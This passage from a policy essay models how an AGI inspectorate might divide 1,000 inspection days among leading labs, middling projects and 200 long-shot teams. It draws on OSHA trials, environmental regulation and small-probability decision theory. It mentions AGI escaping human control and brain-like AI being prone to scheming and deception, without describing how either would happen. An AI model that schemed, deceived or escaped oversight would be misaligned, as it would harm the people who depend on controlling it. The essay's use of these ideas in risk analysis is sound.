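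His estimate of the hardware is also far from settled. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he discusses a forecast from the prediction site Metaculus that is orders of magnitude higher. If the forecast is right, few small teams could afford to train an AGI. Meanwhile, language models have continued to improve. The Future of Life Institute says that Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software this year, and that some runs cost less than $50. This makes a hidden limit on language models less plausible than it was in 2025, though it does not prove that they will reach AGI.

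Byrnes thinks regulation of researchers who play with small models is so unlikely that it is hardly worth discussing. He also says that nearly all the people he considers most dangerous describe their work in safety terms such as "controllability" and "robustness", and he thinks most of them are sincere. An inspector who only counted mentions of safety would therefore rate some of them highly.

### What one success would reveal

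Someone who thinks Byrnes is probably wrong should still think again if a long shot succeeds. Suppose an inspector believes there is a 10% probability that AGI is easy, in the sense that a small team with the right idea could build it. In that case each long shot has a 0.41% chance of success. If AGI is hard, each has only a 0.01% chance. The average is the same as in the illustrative portfolio:

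0.10 × 0.41% + 0.90 × 0.01% = 0.05%

Now one long shot succeeds. Most of its chance, 0.041 of the 0.05 percentage points, came from the possibility that AGI is easy. The probability that AGI is easy therefore rises from 10% to

0.041 ÷ 0.05 = 82%

If one long shot succeeds, the chance of success for each of the other 199 rises from 0.05% to about 0.34%, even if none of them copies it. The chance that at least one of them succeeds in the same period rises from about 7% to 46%. A leading developer's success would be less informative, since it might only show what a company can do with nearly $10 billion of computing per quarter.

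The size of the jump depends on the invented numbers. Here a long shot is 41 times as likely to succeed if AGI is easy as it is if AGI is hard. If it were only five times as likely, one success would put the probability that AGI is easy at 36%.

The first project's H includes the harm done by its own AGI and by people who copy its method or start looking because they have seen that it can work. A team that publishes its code would be copied sooner and by more people than one that keeps quiet, so openness matters especially for long shots. Adding all the harm that followed to the first project's H would be a mistake. If AGI is easy, some of the other groups would have built it anyway, and an inspector who counted their disasters against each of the 200 long shots would count the same disasters many times.

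### Dividing 1,000 days by harm

An inspectorate that followed H alone would give each project its share of the total:

days for a project = 1,000 × H ÷ (sum of all H)

In the illustrative portfolio the leading developers contribute 5 to the sum, the middling projects 40 and the long shots 1,000, which makes 1,045.

| Group | Projects | Share of the summed H | Days for the group | Days per project |
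|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading developers | 5 | 0.5% | 5 | 1 |
| Middling projects | 20 | 3.8% | 38 | 1.9 |
| Long shots | 200 | 95.7% | 957 | 4.8 |

Each leading developer is 200 times as likely as a long shot to build AGI and carries 40 times the expected harm, but it would get about one day of an inspector's time, compared with 4.8 days for each long shot. One day would hardly be enough to meet the people in charge of security. The long shots would not gain much either. If set-up takes ten days, an inspector could not finish it in 4.8, though set-up at a five-person company should take less time.

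The result also gets worse as the list grows. If 100 people registered companies that claimed to be building AGI but did no work, and the inspectors gave each an H of 5, the five leaders' total would fall from 4.8 days to 3.2. Some projects like this already exist, including the 39 that the 2020 census listed separately because they showed little or no AGI work.

Defenders of the rule therefore need a minimum test of plausibility, and the census's check for real work is a good start. A project should also have the resources its method requires, and be able to give a reason the method might work that a competent outsider can't immediately dismiss. A team like the one Byrnes imagines could pass with a single GPU, while a start-up that says it needs a huge data centre but has no money would fail.

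Two-hour checks of all 200 long shots would use 50 days. If 20 passed and the inspectors divided the remaining 950 days according to H, each long shot that passed would get 33 days, each middling project 13, and each leader still less than seven. A pass-or-fail test removes the hopeless projects, but the inspectors would then be treating a project that barely passed as if it were as likely to succeed as OpenAI.

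H is much more useful for choosing among projects with similar odds. If every long shot has the same p, ranking them by H gives the same order as ranking by p × H. An inspector who cannot tell which of 20 obscure teams is most likely to succeed can reasonably start with the one that has the worst security and plans to publish everything. The inspector would have to decide separately how much time to give the leading projects, taking their better odds into account.

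### If any AGI could be catastrophic

Some people think that an AGI built with anything like current methods would probably escape human control, whoever built it. If so, H hardly differs between projects. Suppose a careful developer's AGI would have an 80% chance of causing a global catastrophe and a careless developer's would have a 95% chance. If the catastrophe is equally bad in both cases, the careless project's H is only about 1.2 times the careful one's, and the rule would spread the 1,000 days almost evenly over all 225 projects. If the chances were instead 5% and 50%, the careless project's H would be ten times the careful one's.

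The portfolio assumes that a long shot's AGI is five times as likely as a leader's to cause the catastrophe. Because a probability cannot exceed 100%, this requires a leader's AGI to have at most a 20% chance of causing it. Anyone who thinks the leaders are more dangerous than that has to accept a smaller ratio, and so has less reason to move inspectors away from them.

Most experts seem to think AI could turn out either well or badly. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and 72% wanted safety research to have a higher priority. A 10% risk leaves plenty of room for a careless developer to do worse than a careful one, though the figures do not show how much worse.

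The choice of method may matter more than the developer's care. Byrnes expects brain-like AI to be much more prone to scheming and deception than language models. If he is right, a conscientious team building brain-like AI could be more dangerous if it succeeded than a careless company building a language model. Inspectors would then have to understand how a project's system learns, because the size of its safety staff could be misleading.

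### Frightening claims

A project's founders, or its enemies, can also say that its success would be terrible. *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), a short dialogue by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes the underlying problem. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a large reward. Pascal doesn't believe him, but the mugger keeps raising the promised reward until handing over the wallet has the higher expected value, even at the tiny probability Pascal gives the promise. Pascal then hands it over.

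An inspectorate that allocates its days by H alone ignores each project's probability of success, so it would be easier to fool than Pascal, who multiplied the reward by its probability. If one more start-up joined the list and persuaded the inspectors that its AGI would be 1,000 times as harmful as a leader's, it would get 489 of the 1,000 days.

One answer is to cap H. If a leader's AGI has a 10% chance of causing human extinction, and extinction is the worst outcome the inspectors consider, then no project can have more than ten times a leader's H. The same start-up would get at most nine and a half days. Counting the loss of future generations would not raise the cap, because that loss would be just as great if a leader caused the extinction.

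Inspectors should also estimate H from what they can see, rather than from a project's own description. Few companies want more inspections, so they are more likely to hide dangers than to exaggerate them, though start-ups that badly want attention may be exceptions. Alexander rejects the popular theory that warnings from the big AI companies are a marketing trick, because researchers without ties to these companies are just as worried, and the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. This evidence is a good reason to take AGI risk seriously in general, but it doesn't support an unknown start-up's claims about its own product.

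The portfolio's long shots are also more probable than the mugger's promise. People buy insurance against misfortunes with odds of about one in 2,000. When someone argued online that AI progress might stall for decades, Byrnes agreed that there was no guarantee it would continue, but called a guarantee "the wrong threshold" for deciding whether to prepare. Philosophers disagree about whether some probabilities are small enough to ignore, but an inspectorate does not have to settle that before it turns away a start-up with no code, no experiments and no account of how its method would work, however terrible the outcome the start-up predicts.

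## The case for going where scrutiny changes most

An inspector can waste a day at a very dangerous project if the visit changes nothing there. The third approach therefore assigns each day of scrutiny to the project where it would remove the most expected harm. The odds of success (p) and conditional harm (H) still matter, because a visit cannot remove more expected harm than the project poses, but they no longer determine the allocation on their own.

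### Expected harm as a stand-in

The obvious compromise between the earlier rules is to divide time in proportion to p × H. In the illustrative portfolio, p × H totals 0.5 units for the leading developers, 0.4 for the middling projects and 0.5 for the long shots, so the groups would get 357, 286 and 357 days respectively. That is about 71 days for each leading developer, 14 for each middling project and just under two for each long shot.

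This uses everything the inspectors know about p and H, but it measures what is at stake rather than what a visit would achieve. Two projects with the same expected harm get the same time, even if one would fix its problems within a week and the other would need a year. *Evaluating and Improving Risk Formulas for Allocating Limited Budgets* (Cox, 2012) reports simulations in which simple formulas, such as probability times impact, sometimes achieved only 60% of the risk reduction possible with the same money. Ranking by risk reduction per unit of cost achieved 98% to 100%, except with the smallest budgets.

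The product can also mislead when its two factors are correlated, a problem that Cox (2008) describes in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, a paper on terrorism. Suppose a middling project might rush, with a 1.5% chance of success and an H of 3, or take its time, with a 0.5% chance and an H of 1. If both are equally likely, multiplying the averages gives 0.02 units, but the expected harm is actually 0.025, because the project is more likely to succeed when it rushes, which is also when H is higher.

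The proportional split is exactly right if every doubling of the time spent at a project removes the same share of its harm, so that going from one day to two helps as much as going from 50 to 100. Cotton-Barratt, in *Areas of endeavour*, argues that research fields behave roughly like this. He also conjectures that people who know the benefit of solving each problem, but not its difficulty, should work on all of them at once in proportion to the benefits. The same argument could apply to inspectors who don't know how hard each project would be to make safer. But he warns that the pattern can break down near the beginning of a field, so it may not hold for a long-shot project that gets only two days of scrutiny.

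### The best use of 1,000 days

Suppose instead that x days of scrutiny leave a fraction exp(−x/20) of a project's expected harm. Twenty days would remove 63% of it and 40 days 86%, with each day achieving a little less than the one before. The inspectors want to make the total that remains as small as possible:

harm left = sum over all projects of p × H × exp(−x ÷ 20)

The days must add up to 1,000, and no project can get fewer than zero. If a project has already had x days, the next one removes

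(p × H ÷ 20) × exp(−x ÷ 20)

In the best split, this figure is the same for every project that gets any time. If it were higher at one project than at another, the inspectors could do better by moving a day from the lower one to the higher one.

The first day removes 0.005 units at a leading developer, 0.001 at a middling project and 0.000125 at a long shot, so the inspectors start with the leaders. After 20 × ln 5, or about 32 days at each, the next day there is worth only 0.001, the same as the first day at a middling project. From then on they add time equally at all 25, keeping each leader 32 days ahead. If a middling project ends up with m days, then

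5 × (m + 32.2) + 20 × m = 1,000

which gives m ≈ 34, and about 66 days for each leader. When the time runs out, one more day at any of the 25 would still remove 0.00019 units. The first day at a long shot would remove only 0.000125, so no long shot gets an inspection.

The same curve can score the other rules.

| Rule | Days per leader | Days per middling project | Days per long shot | Harm removed, out of 1.4 |
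|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal time | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 0.28 |
| Leaders only | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| By odds of success, p | 125 | 12.5 | 0.6 | 0.70 |
| By conditional harm, H | 1 | 1.9 | 4.8 | 0.17 |
| By expected harm, p × H | 71 | 14 | 1.8 | 0.73 |
| By marginal effect | 66 | 34 | 0 | 0.81 |

The last rule was certain to win because it was built to maximise the same curve used to score the rules, so the margins are more informative than the win itself. Allocating time according to p × H achieves 91% of the best result, which makes it a rough but decent substitute. Allocating it according to H alone does worse than giving every project the same time. The leaders-only plan wastes most of its days, since almost nothing remains to be found at a leader after the first 100 days.

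The curve surely overstates how much harm inspectors can remove, since it implies that 66 days would remove 96% of a leader's expected harm. If they could remove at most half the harm at any project, the best split would stay the same but every figure in the last column would halve.

### What the zero depends on

The best split gives the long shots no inspection time, even though they still account for 0.5 units of harm, or 84% of all the harm that remains. They get none because that harm is divided into 200 small pieces, and an inspector can work on only one at a time.

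The allocation of zero days to long shots is also fragile. If the inspectorate had about 1,200 days, a fifth more than it has now, a first day at a long shot would be worth spending. A single long shot would also deserve some time if its expected harm were 0.0037 instead of 0.0025, and no one can estimate expected harm to within 50%. If a large funding round or a surprising result raised one long shot's chance of success to 1%, that project would deserve about 50 days, more than any middling project, because its H is higher.

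The answer also depends on how fast we assume scrutiny works. The 20-day figure is the time scrutiny takes to remove 63% of a project's harm.

| Time needed to remove 63% of the harm | Days per leader | Days per middling project | Days per long shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days everywhere | 66 | 34 | 0 |
| 10 days everywhere | 39 | 23 | 1.8 |
| 40 days everywhere | 92 | 27 | 0 |
| 20 days, but 5 at long shots | 53 | 20 | 1.6 |
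| 20 days, after other evaluators have spent 40 at each leader | 34 | 42 | 0 |

Long shots start to get inspection time once the figure falls below about 17 days. The fourth row may be the most realistic, because an inspector can read everything a five-person team has written in much less time than it takes to understand a company of thousands. In that row, the long shots together get about a third of the budget. But if each visit begins with several days of set-up that achieve nothing, the case for visiting long shots is weaker.

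In the last row, scrutiny shifts from the leaders to the middling projects because the other evaluators have already removed 86% of each leader's expected harm in their 40 days. METR and Britain's AI Security Institute already test some leaders' models, so an inspectorate that ignores their work may spend weeks rediscovering what they found.

A different curve could change the result even more. *Pareto-distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* reports that Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, has modelled the returns to GiveWell, a charity evaluator, with a curve that flattens much more slowly. If the portfolio followed that curve, about 946 of the 1,000 days would go to the leaders, but nobody knows which curve fits inspections of AI companies.

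### One duty for 200 projects

All these calculations assume that inspectors deal with projects one at a time, but some measures reach every project at once. Suppose the law required every AGI project to register, name a responsible person, and report large purchases of compute, serious incidents and plans to publish a model. Suppose too that running the scheme took 50 days a year and removed 20% of the long shots' expected harm. Both numbers are invented, like the others in the portfolio.

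The scheme would remove 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 units of harm. Taking 50 days away from the leaders and middling projects would increase harm by about 0.01 units, because those are the least useful of the 1,000 days. The exchange would be worthwhile even if the scheme removed only 2% of the long shots' harm. If only the 129 long shots that the inspectors know about ever registered, the scheme would still remove about 0.06 units.

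So an undemanding measure that covers a whole class of projects can be worthwhile even when inspecting any one of them is not. The three legal thresholds in California, New York and the EU mostly exclude small projects, and the arithmetic gives no reason to inspect them. But it suggests that an annual form would be worthwhile if it were short. If each of the 200 long-shot teams took two days to complete it, they would spend 400 days on it in total, eight times as many as the inspectorate does.

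Environmental regulators have long faced the same problem with farms, dry cleaners and septic tanks. For *When risk-based regulation aims low*, Black and Baldwin (2012) worked with the agencies of England and Wales, Scotland, Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland. They found that officials mostly used the same methods for low risks as for high ones, only less often or less intensively. The proportional split treats the portfolio the same way, with two-day visits to long shots.

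Black and Baldwin point out that "low risk" in such agencies means "low priority", and they divide the category in two ways. A risk is inherently low if the activity could not do intolerable harm, and "net" low if it could but good management prevents it. Either kind may be stable, or change or accumulate before the regulator next reviews its strategy.

| | Stable | May change or accumulate |
|---|---|---|
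| Inherently low | Cannot do intolerable harm, and will probably stay that way | Harmless as things stand, but operations may change or many small harms may add up |
| Net low | Dangerous without good management, which is likely to last | Dangerous without good management, which may lapse |

Long shots do not quite fit any of these boxes. They are not inherently low risks, because their success could be terrible, but the difficulty of building AGI keeps the risk down mostly without the help of good management. The scheme also assumes that the regulator understands the causes of harm fairly well and that the damage is fairly easy to repair, and neither is true of AGI. Because one good idea or one large investment can change a team's odds, the nearest match is the bottom right-hand box, which calls for the most attention.

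Black and Baldwin list 22 tools for all four kinds of risk. Some are rules about who has to register or hold a licence. Others are ways to gather information without a full inspection, through self-certification, outside auditors or "proxy" measurements. The rest are meant to change behaviour through advice, collaboration with an industry, or financial incentives. In Northern Ireland, for example, a landfill tax rebate for those who followed the waste rules significantly increased compliance.

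The regulation of septic tanks is an example of how the tools can be combined. England and Wales have more than 350,000 tanks, many near lakes and rivers, and their owners rarely think about them. At a workshop, regulators quickly ruled out routine inspections as too expensive. They preferred to sample the water downstream and look more closely where it was dirty. They also preferred to ask owners to certify their own tanks, run information campaigns, and work with industry on better design and installation.

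An AGI inspectorate could do something similar. Records from cloud companies would serve the same purpose as water samples, although they would miss a team that trained on its own machines. As the equivalent of improving tanks, the inspectorate could fund free software that stores models securely by default, which would help a careless team even if nobody had found that team.

A regulator could also use inspections that others already carry out. England's Environment Agency let the assurance companies that check pig and poultry farms for supermarkets inspect on its behalf, and cut its own visits from twice a year to once every three years. Investors already look into start-ups before they buy a stake, though they may check little more than the founders' CVs. A regulator could ask them to confirm a few facts about security. Julia Black, interviewed in The Regulatory Review's *Risk-Based Regulatory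 Regimes*, warns that third parties can become a source of risk. Investors, for example, have an obvious reason not to report a company they have a stake in.

The right tool also depends on how willing and able a project is to comply. Black and Baldwin expect self-certification to work with firms that are both willing and able, and to fail with those that are neither. A sincere founder with no security expert may need only advice. A rich, secretive company needs someone with the power to demand documents. Field officers told Black and Baldwin that general information and guidance did little to improve compliance, so a leaflet for AGI start-ups might not achieve much.

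### Evidence from workplace inspections

The best test of sending inspectors where they will have the largest effect comes from factories, warehouses and nursing homes. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, studied the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which each year listed the workplaces with the highest injury rates in dangerous industries. Local offices often lacked the staff to visit every workplace on their list, so software chose at random which ones they would inspect. The researchers could then compare the workplaces chosen for inspection with similar ones that were not.

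Each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a 9% drop. According to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024), the researchers valued this at about $125,000, roughly 35 times what the inspection cost OSHA. An earlier study by the same group found a 9.4% drop after random inspections in California.

The effect may be smaller than that. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, Arnold Ventures, reports the preregistered analysis. It found that injuries fell 4% at inspected workplaces, or 0.8 injuries per workplace, a result that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. That analysis probably underestimates the effect, because it covers a shorter period and does not adjust for comparison workplaces that OSHA inspected later.

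Johnson and colleagues then asked what OSHA could have achieved with the same number of visits. They trained one statistical model to predict how many injuries each workplace would have without an inspection, and another to predict how many an inspection would prevent. According to the figures Conversable Economist quotes, choosing the workplaces with the largest predicted effect would have averted 2.2 times as many injuries as the actual programme. Choosing those with the most predicted injuries would have averted 2.1 times as many, and simply choosing those with the most injuries over several past years would have averted 1.9 times as many.

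At OSHA, knowing where the danger was gave nearly all the benefit of knowing where inspections worked best, which is good news for anyone who has to rely on expected harm. But OSHA had years of injury records, and an AGI inspectorate has none. Every workplace on OSHA's lists was also already dangerous. Johnson and colleagues report average injury rates of about three times the national figure on one list and nearly six times on the other. The study therefore provides little evidence about inspecting places that look safe, which is what inspectors would need to judge long-shot AGI projects. And OSHA was choosing where to make fairly standard visits, while AGI inspectors must also decide how long to stay.

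Sending inspectors where they have the largest effect also rewards stubbornness. If a leading developer ignored everything the inspectors told it, more scrutiny there would change nothing, and under this rule the inspectorate would move that developer's 66 days elsewhere. Black and Baldwin call this a choice between "easy wins" and "hard cases". Choosing the easy wins leaves the worst operators effectively unregulated, and companies that cooperate may resent getting all the visits. The inspectorate would do better to ask for stronger powers, such as fines, so that visiting the stubborn company had some effect. Until it got them, it would have to keep visiting that company now and then, if only to avoid teaching the others that refusal works.

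Inspectors may also be tempted to measure the wrong effect of their work. Conversable Economist argues that the US tax authority audits many low-income claimants because their mistakes are easy to prove, although little money is at stake. An AGI inspectorate that measured its success by the number of violations it found could similarly spend its time pursuing late forms from five-person start-ups.

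### Random visits

Inspectors who follow any rule based on estimates can keep making the same mistake. If they wrongly believe that a kind of project is harmless, they never visit one and never find out. The Regulatory Review's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* (2013) argues that choosing workplaces by their reported injury rates alone sent OSHA to many "sheep in wolves' clothing", firms that followed all the rules, while it missed serious dangers elsewhere. Inspecting some apparently low-risk places at random would test the estimates.

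Random inspections also have practical advantages. Black and Baldwin note that choosing the sites costs almost nothing, that nobody can complain of unfair treatment, and that with enough publicity the visits can deter people who are never inspected. Random inspections are also better than fixed exemptions at detecting changes in risk.

Publicity may be essential for deterrence. Johnson and colleagues compared workplaces just above and just below the injury rate that put them on OSHA's list. Those just above the cutoff were about 30 percentage points more likely to be inspected, but the ones that were not inspected had no fewer injuries than workplaces just below it. They could hardly have responded to the threat of inspection, because OSHA did not tell workplaces they were on the list until an inspector arrived, and the cutoff changed from year to year. An AGI inspectorate that wanted to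 deter carelessness would have to announce the lottery and probably publish some of its findings.

Suppose it drew 20 of the 200 long shots and spent two days at each. Those 40 days would directly remove about 0.005 units of harm, compared with about 0.008 if they were spent at the leaders and middling projects. Deterrence and learning would have to make up the difference of 0.003, which is less than 1% of the long shots' expected harm. That seems a small loss to accept for checking the assumptions behind all the other decisions.

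Twenty random visits are good for discovering common faults, but finding rare ones takes tips, reports and the signals that move a project up the list. If one long shot in ten were storing its models without any protection, the inspectors would have an 89% chance of finding at least one. If only one team among the 200 had a working new method, the inspectors would have a 10% chance of visiting it, and might not recognise what they saw.

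### Measuring what scrutiny does

The main objection to this approach is that nobody has measured what scrutiny does to an AGI project. The 20-day curve and the 20% for the reporting duty are both guesses. An inspectorate that uses p × H has to guess two numbers for each project, and this rule adds a third, the effect of scrutiny, which may be the hardest to guess. That effect varies even in ordinary regulation. Black and Baldwin cite research suggesting that inspections can have little effect on compliance, although OSHA's seem to have had some.

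Scrutiny of AI companies is also too shallow to have produced much evidence of its effects. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most outside assessments rely on public information and publicly available products. When evaluators see inside a company, the developer can substantially influence the timing, the scope and what the evaluators publish. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that Anthropic and G42, an Emirati company, firmly commit to outside reviews of whether they follow their safety policies. Other companies promise such reviews only when they see fit, or only for security. Without knowing whether a company follows its own policy, outsiders cannot tell if a visit made it comply more closely.

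Supporters of the rule can reply that inspectors could find out as OSHA did. Inspectors cannot visit every long shot anyway, so choosing at random would deprive nobody. They might spend a day at each of 100 long shots, leave another 100 alone, and check all 200 a year later for basic protections, such as limits on who can copy a model. If 80% of the unvisited teams lacked these protections but only 60% of the visited ones did, the gap would be hard to attribute to luck, which would produce one that large only about once in 500 trials. The study would use a tenth of the year's budget, not counting the follow-up checks, but the results would be useful for years.

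A more realistic effect would be harder to detect. If visits cut the share of unprotected teams by 9%, the same proportion by which OSHA's visits cut injuries, that share would fall from 80% to 73%, and a gap of that size could easily be chance. OSHA's study included more than 13,000 workplaces, more than there are AGI projects to inspect, and its registered analysis was still inconclusive.

No such trial could measure how well scrutiny prevents catastrophe, the harm that matters most. On the portfolio's numbers, the 200 long shots together would produce an AGI about once in ten periods, and a catastrophe less often than that. Inspectors cannot wait to count catastrophes in each half of the sample, and the first one might leave nobody to adjust the rule. They would have to measure locks, tests and incident reports instead, and argue separately that these prevent disasters. Companies might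 also learn to improve only what the inspectors measured.

The leading developers pose a further difficulty, because there are only five of them and no sensible government would leave one uninspected for an experiment. It could still choose at random which companies get a security inspection first and which get model tests first, so that companies waiting for either one serve as a comparison for those that have had it. Five companies are too few for statistically strong results, but after several rounds the inspectors would at least know which of their findings had led to fixes.

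## Whether many tiny chances add up to a large one

One long shot in the illustrative portfolio has a 0.05% chance of building AGI, about the same as the chance of tossing eleven heads in a row. Most people would ignore a chance that small, but an inspectorate has 200 such projects to consider. Whether it can ignore all of them depends partly on how much they tend to succeed or fail together, and partly on whether a probability can be too small to act on, which philosophers dispute.

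### From one project to 200

A project that succeeds with probability p fails with probability 1 − p. If n projects are independent, meaning that one project's success leaves the others' chances unchanged, they all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. Therefore

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The chance that at least one of the 200 long shots succeeds is 1 − 0.9995^200, or 9.5%. Adding up the 200 chances gives 10%, which is slightly too high because it counts the rare cases with two successes twice. Adding is much less accurate for larger groups. It would give 3,000 long shots a 150% chance of at least one success, while the formula gives 78%. Biosecurity researchers use the same formula for laboratories that might each release a pathogen.

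By the same formula, the five leading developers have a 41% chance of producing at least one AGI, and the 20 middling projects have an 18% chance. The long shots as a group are therefore about half as likely to produce one as the middling projects as a group.

They look less important to someone who cares only whether anybody builds AGI. Without them, the chance of that is

1 − 0.9^5 × 0.99^20 = 51.7%

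and with them it is 56.3%. They add only 4.6 percentage points because, in about half the cases where a long shot succeeds, a leading developer or a middling project succeeds as well. A government deciding whether to prepare for AGI at all can use the smaller figure. A government that fears AGI in careless hands needs the 9.5%, since a careless team's AGI could do harm even if a careful company already had one.

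Now suppose that only the first AGI can do much harm. If every project is as likely to succeed early in the period as late, a long shot has about a 6.8% chance of being first. The long shots' expected harm then falls from 0.5 units to 0.34, but the leaders' falls almost as much, from 0.5 to 0.36, because another project sometimes beats them too. The comparison changes more if long shots rely on copied methods and cheaper computers, and so always finish behind any larger project that succeeds in the period. Their expected harm then drops to 0.23.

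### Successes that come together

In reality the projects are not independent. Their researchers read the same papers, use similar chips and face the same unanswered question of how hard AGI is to build. The two-world model, which earlier showed how much one success would reveal, includes a shared cause of this kind: with 10% probability AGI is easy, and each long shot's chance is 0.41% instead of 0.01%. At least one of the 200 then succeeds with a probability of 56% if AGI is easy and 2% if it is hard, so overall the chance is

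0.10 × 56% + 0.90 × 2% = 7.4%

In a more extreme case, there is a 1% probability that every long shot has a 5% chance of success, and otherwise they all fail. Each one's average chance is still 0.05%. If they do have a 5% chance, about ten would succeed and at least one almost certainly would, so the overall chance of at least one success is 1%.

| | Independent projects | Two-world model | Extreme case |
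|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one success | 9.5% | 7.4% | 1.0% |
| Chance of two or more | 0.5% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Average number of successes, when there are any | 1.05 | 1.35 | 10 |
| Chance that a long shot's AGI causes a global catastrophe | 4.9% | 4.3% | 1.0% |

In the bottom row, a long shot's AGI is assumed to have a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, five times a leader's 10%, consistent with the portfolio's values of H.

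Shared causes make it less likely that at least one project succeeds, but the successes come in clusters. The expected number of successes stays at 0.1 in every column, so the long shots' expected harm stays at 0.5 units, and an inspectorate that divides its days by p × H would divide them the same way. But expected harm counts ten disasters as ten times as bad as one, which makes no sense if the first disaster kills everyone. For someone who worries mainly about extinction, the extreme case is about a fifth as dangerous as the independent one.

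If small teams could build AGI, the leading developers would also find it easier to build. Suppose each leader has a 46% chance of success if AGI is easy and a 6% chance if it is hard, while each middling project has a 5.5% chance if it is easy and a 0.5% chance if it is hard. This keeps their average chances at 10% and 1%. The long shots then raise the chance that anybody builds AGI from 40.1% to 41.4%. That is only about a quarter of the effect they had when every project was independent, because when a long shot succeeds, a bigger project usually does too.

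Nobody has measured how strongly the chances are linked. The extreme case surely overstates the link, because the projects use different methods. A discovery that let AMI Labs build AGI from models of the physical world might not help Ineffable Intelligence, which relies on reinforcement learning. The chances are probably much more closely linked among projects that share a method than across the field as a whole.

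Clustering matters most for how an inspectorate prepares. Suppose each success calls for 300 days of emergency work to secure the system, test it and warn whoever needs to know. If the projects are independent, the inspectors could nearly always cope within their 1,000 days, since two successes would fall in the same period only about once in 200 periods. In the extreme case, they would suddenly need 3,000 days, perhaps while the leading developers were building AGI as well. The average is 30 days per period either way, so a budget based on the average would not help.

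Insurers see the same difference between house fires, which affect a few customers every year, and earthquakes, which can affect thousands at once. To prepare for earthquakes, they keep large reserves and buy insurance from other companies. An inspectorate could similarly agree in advance to borrow staff from other agencies and outside evaluators. It could also ask for the legal power to impose one emergency measure on every project at once, since it would have no time to negotiate with ten companies separately.

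### Probabilities too small to act on

An inspectorate could avoid most of this arithmetic by ignoring any probability below some cut-off. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, argues that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. Otherwise, he says, they will accept gambles like the mugger's offer to Pascal and very probably end up "poor and on death's door".

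Philosophers and mathematicians have proposed very different cut-offs below which a probability can be ignored. *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, an interview with the philosopher Petra Kosonen, gives several. The naturalist Buffon suggested one in 10,000 in the 18th century, his contemporary Condorcet suggested one in 144,768, and Monton suggests about one in two quadrillion. A long shot's one in 2,000 chance of success is above all of these.

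Lewis (2023), in *Most small probabilities aren’t pascalian*, points out that people routinely insure against or try to reduce risks of between one in 1,000 and one in a million, and consider this prudent. He suggests one in a million as a very conservative limit. He adds that a smaller chance still makes a project proportionally less important, but that this is no reason to dismiss it.

An inspector might object that the relevant probability is the much smaller chance that a visit prevents a catastrophe. On the 20-day curve, two days at a long shot would remove about a tenth of its expected harm. If the project's AGI had a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, the visit would have about a one in 42,000 chance of preventing one. The inspector would skip the visit under Buffon's cut-off but not under Condorcet's. But visits to all 200 long shots would together have about a one in 200 chance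 of preventing a catastrophe, and no one in this debate proposes to ignore a chance that large.

*Against the De Minimis Principle* (Lundgren and Stefánsson, 2020) turns this problem into a general argument. Risk regulators call a risk *de minimis* if it is small enough to ignore. Suppose a chemical gives each person exposed a one in a million chance of dying. In a town of 1,000 people, the chance that it kills anybody is one in 1,000, and the town council might decide to ignore the risk. If 10,000 such towns do the same, the chemical will almost certainly kill someone. The paper argues that a principle for ignoring trivial risks should never lead to ignoring a certain death.

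Lundgren and Stefánsson argue that nobody can properly apply the cut-off to the whole set of risks at once, instead of to each risk separately. A regulator would have to consider everyone the chemical might ever affect, as well as all the other chemicals that people might introduce later. A cut-off is attractive in practice mainly because it saves effort, but this version would take more effort than an ordinary risk assessment.

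Their answer is weaker for AGI than for chemicals. An inspectorate would have to consider only a few hundred projects over a few years, and it could use a rough total. It would not know about every project, but even the 129 long shots on its list would have a 6.2% chance of at least one success if they were independent. In the extreme case, their chance as a group is still 1%, far above any cut-off that Monton, Buffon or Condorcet proposed.

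Even a cut-off for the whole set leads to odd decisions if risks below it count for nothing. Lundgren and Stefánsson imagine an analyst who has to rank two playground paints only by their effects on health. The paints are identical, except that one can cause cancer in children with a very rare condition. If the analyst rounds that risk down to zero, the paints rank equally, although one is clearly better. Similarly, an inspectorate that ignored long shots completely would have no reason to offer them a security tool, even if providing it cost nothing. This objection does not apply to a policy of giving tiny risks less attention.

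### Many asteroids and many defenders

*Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) describes a case that closely resembles the long shots. Many asteroids are heading towards the Earth, and each has a tiny chance of hitting it, but at least one probably will. Each defence system can stop only one asteroid, at a small cost. If every system's operator ignores tiny probabilities, nobody acts, and an asteroid probably hits.

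She also considers a case in which one asteroid will almost certainly hit and each of many defence systems has a tiny chance of stopping it. Again, each operator decides that trying is not worthwhile. A theory that implies nobody should try fails by its own standards, because everyone is worse off when they all follow it.

Kosonen proposes that people ask whether everyone in their position, acting together, has a real chance of making a difference. They could choose a lower cut-off with the others in mind, or evaluate everyone's choices as if one person faced them one after another. Monton proposes something similar for a single person's choices over time.

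The remedy depends on the chances being independent. Kosonen imagines a vast number of people who each meet Pascal's mugger. All their chances depend on whether the mugger has magical powers, so the chance that any of them gets the reward remains tiny however many of them pay. The extreme case for AGI is similar. If small teams can build AGI in only 1% of possible worlds, adding more teams would never raise the chance of a success above 1%.

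Kosonen acknowledges difficulties with acting as part of a group. People would have to decide who belongs to the group, including whether children or intelligent aliens count. What somebody ought to do could also depend on events in a distant galaxy that have nothing to do with them. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise rule for ignoring small probabilities either still lets tiny chances of enormous rewards dominate decisions or produces circular preferences, in which someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

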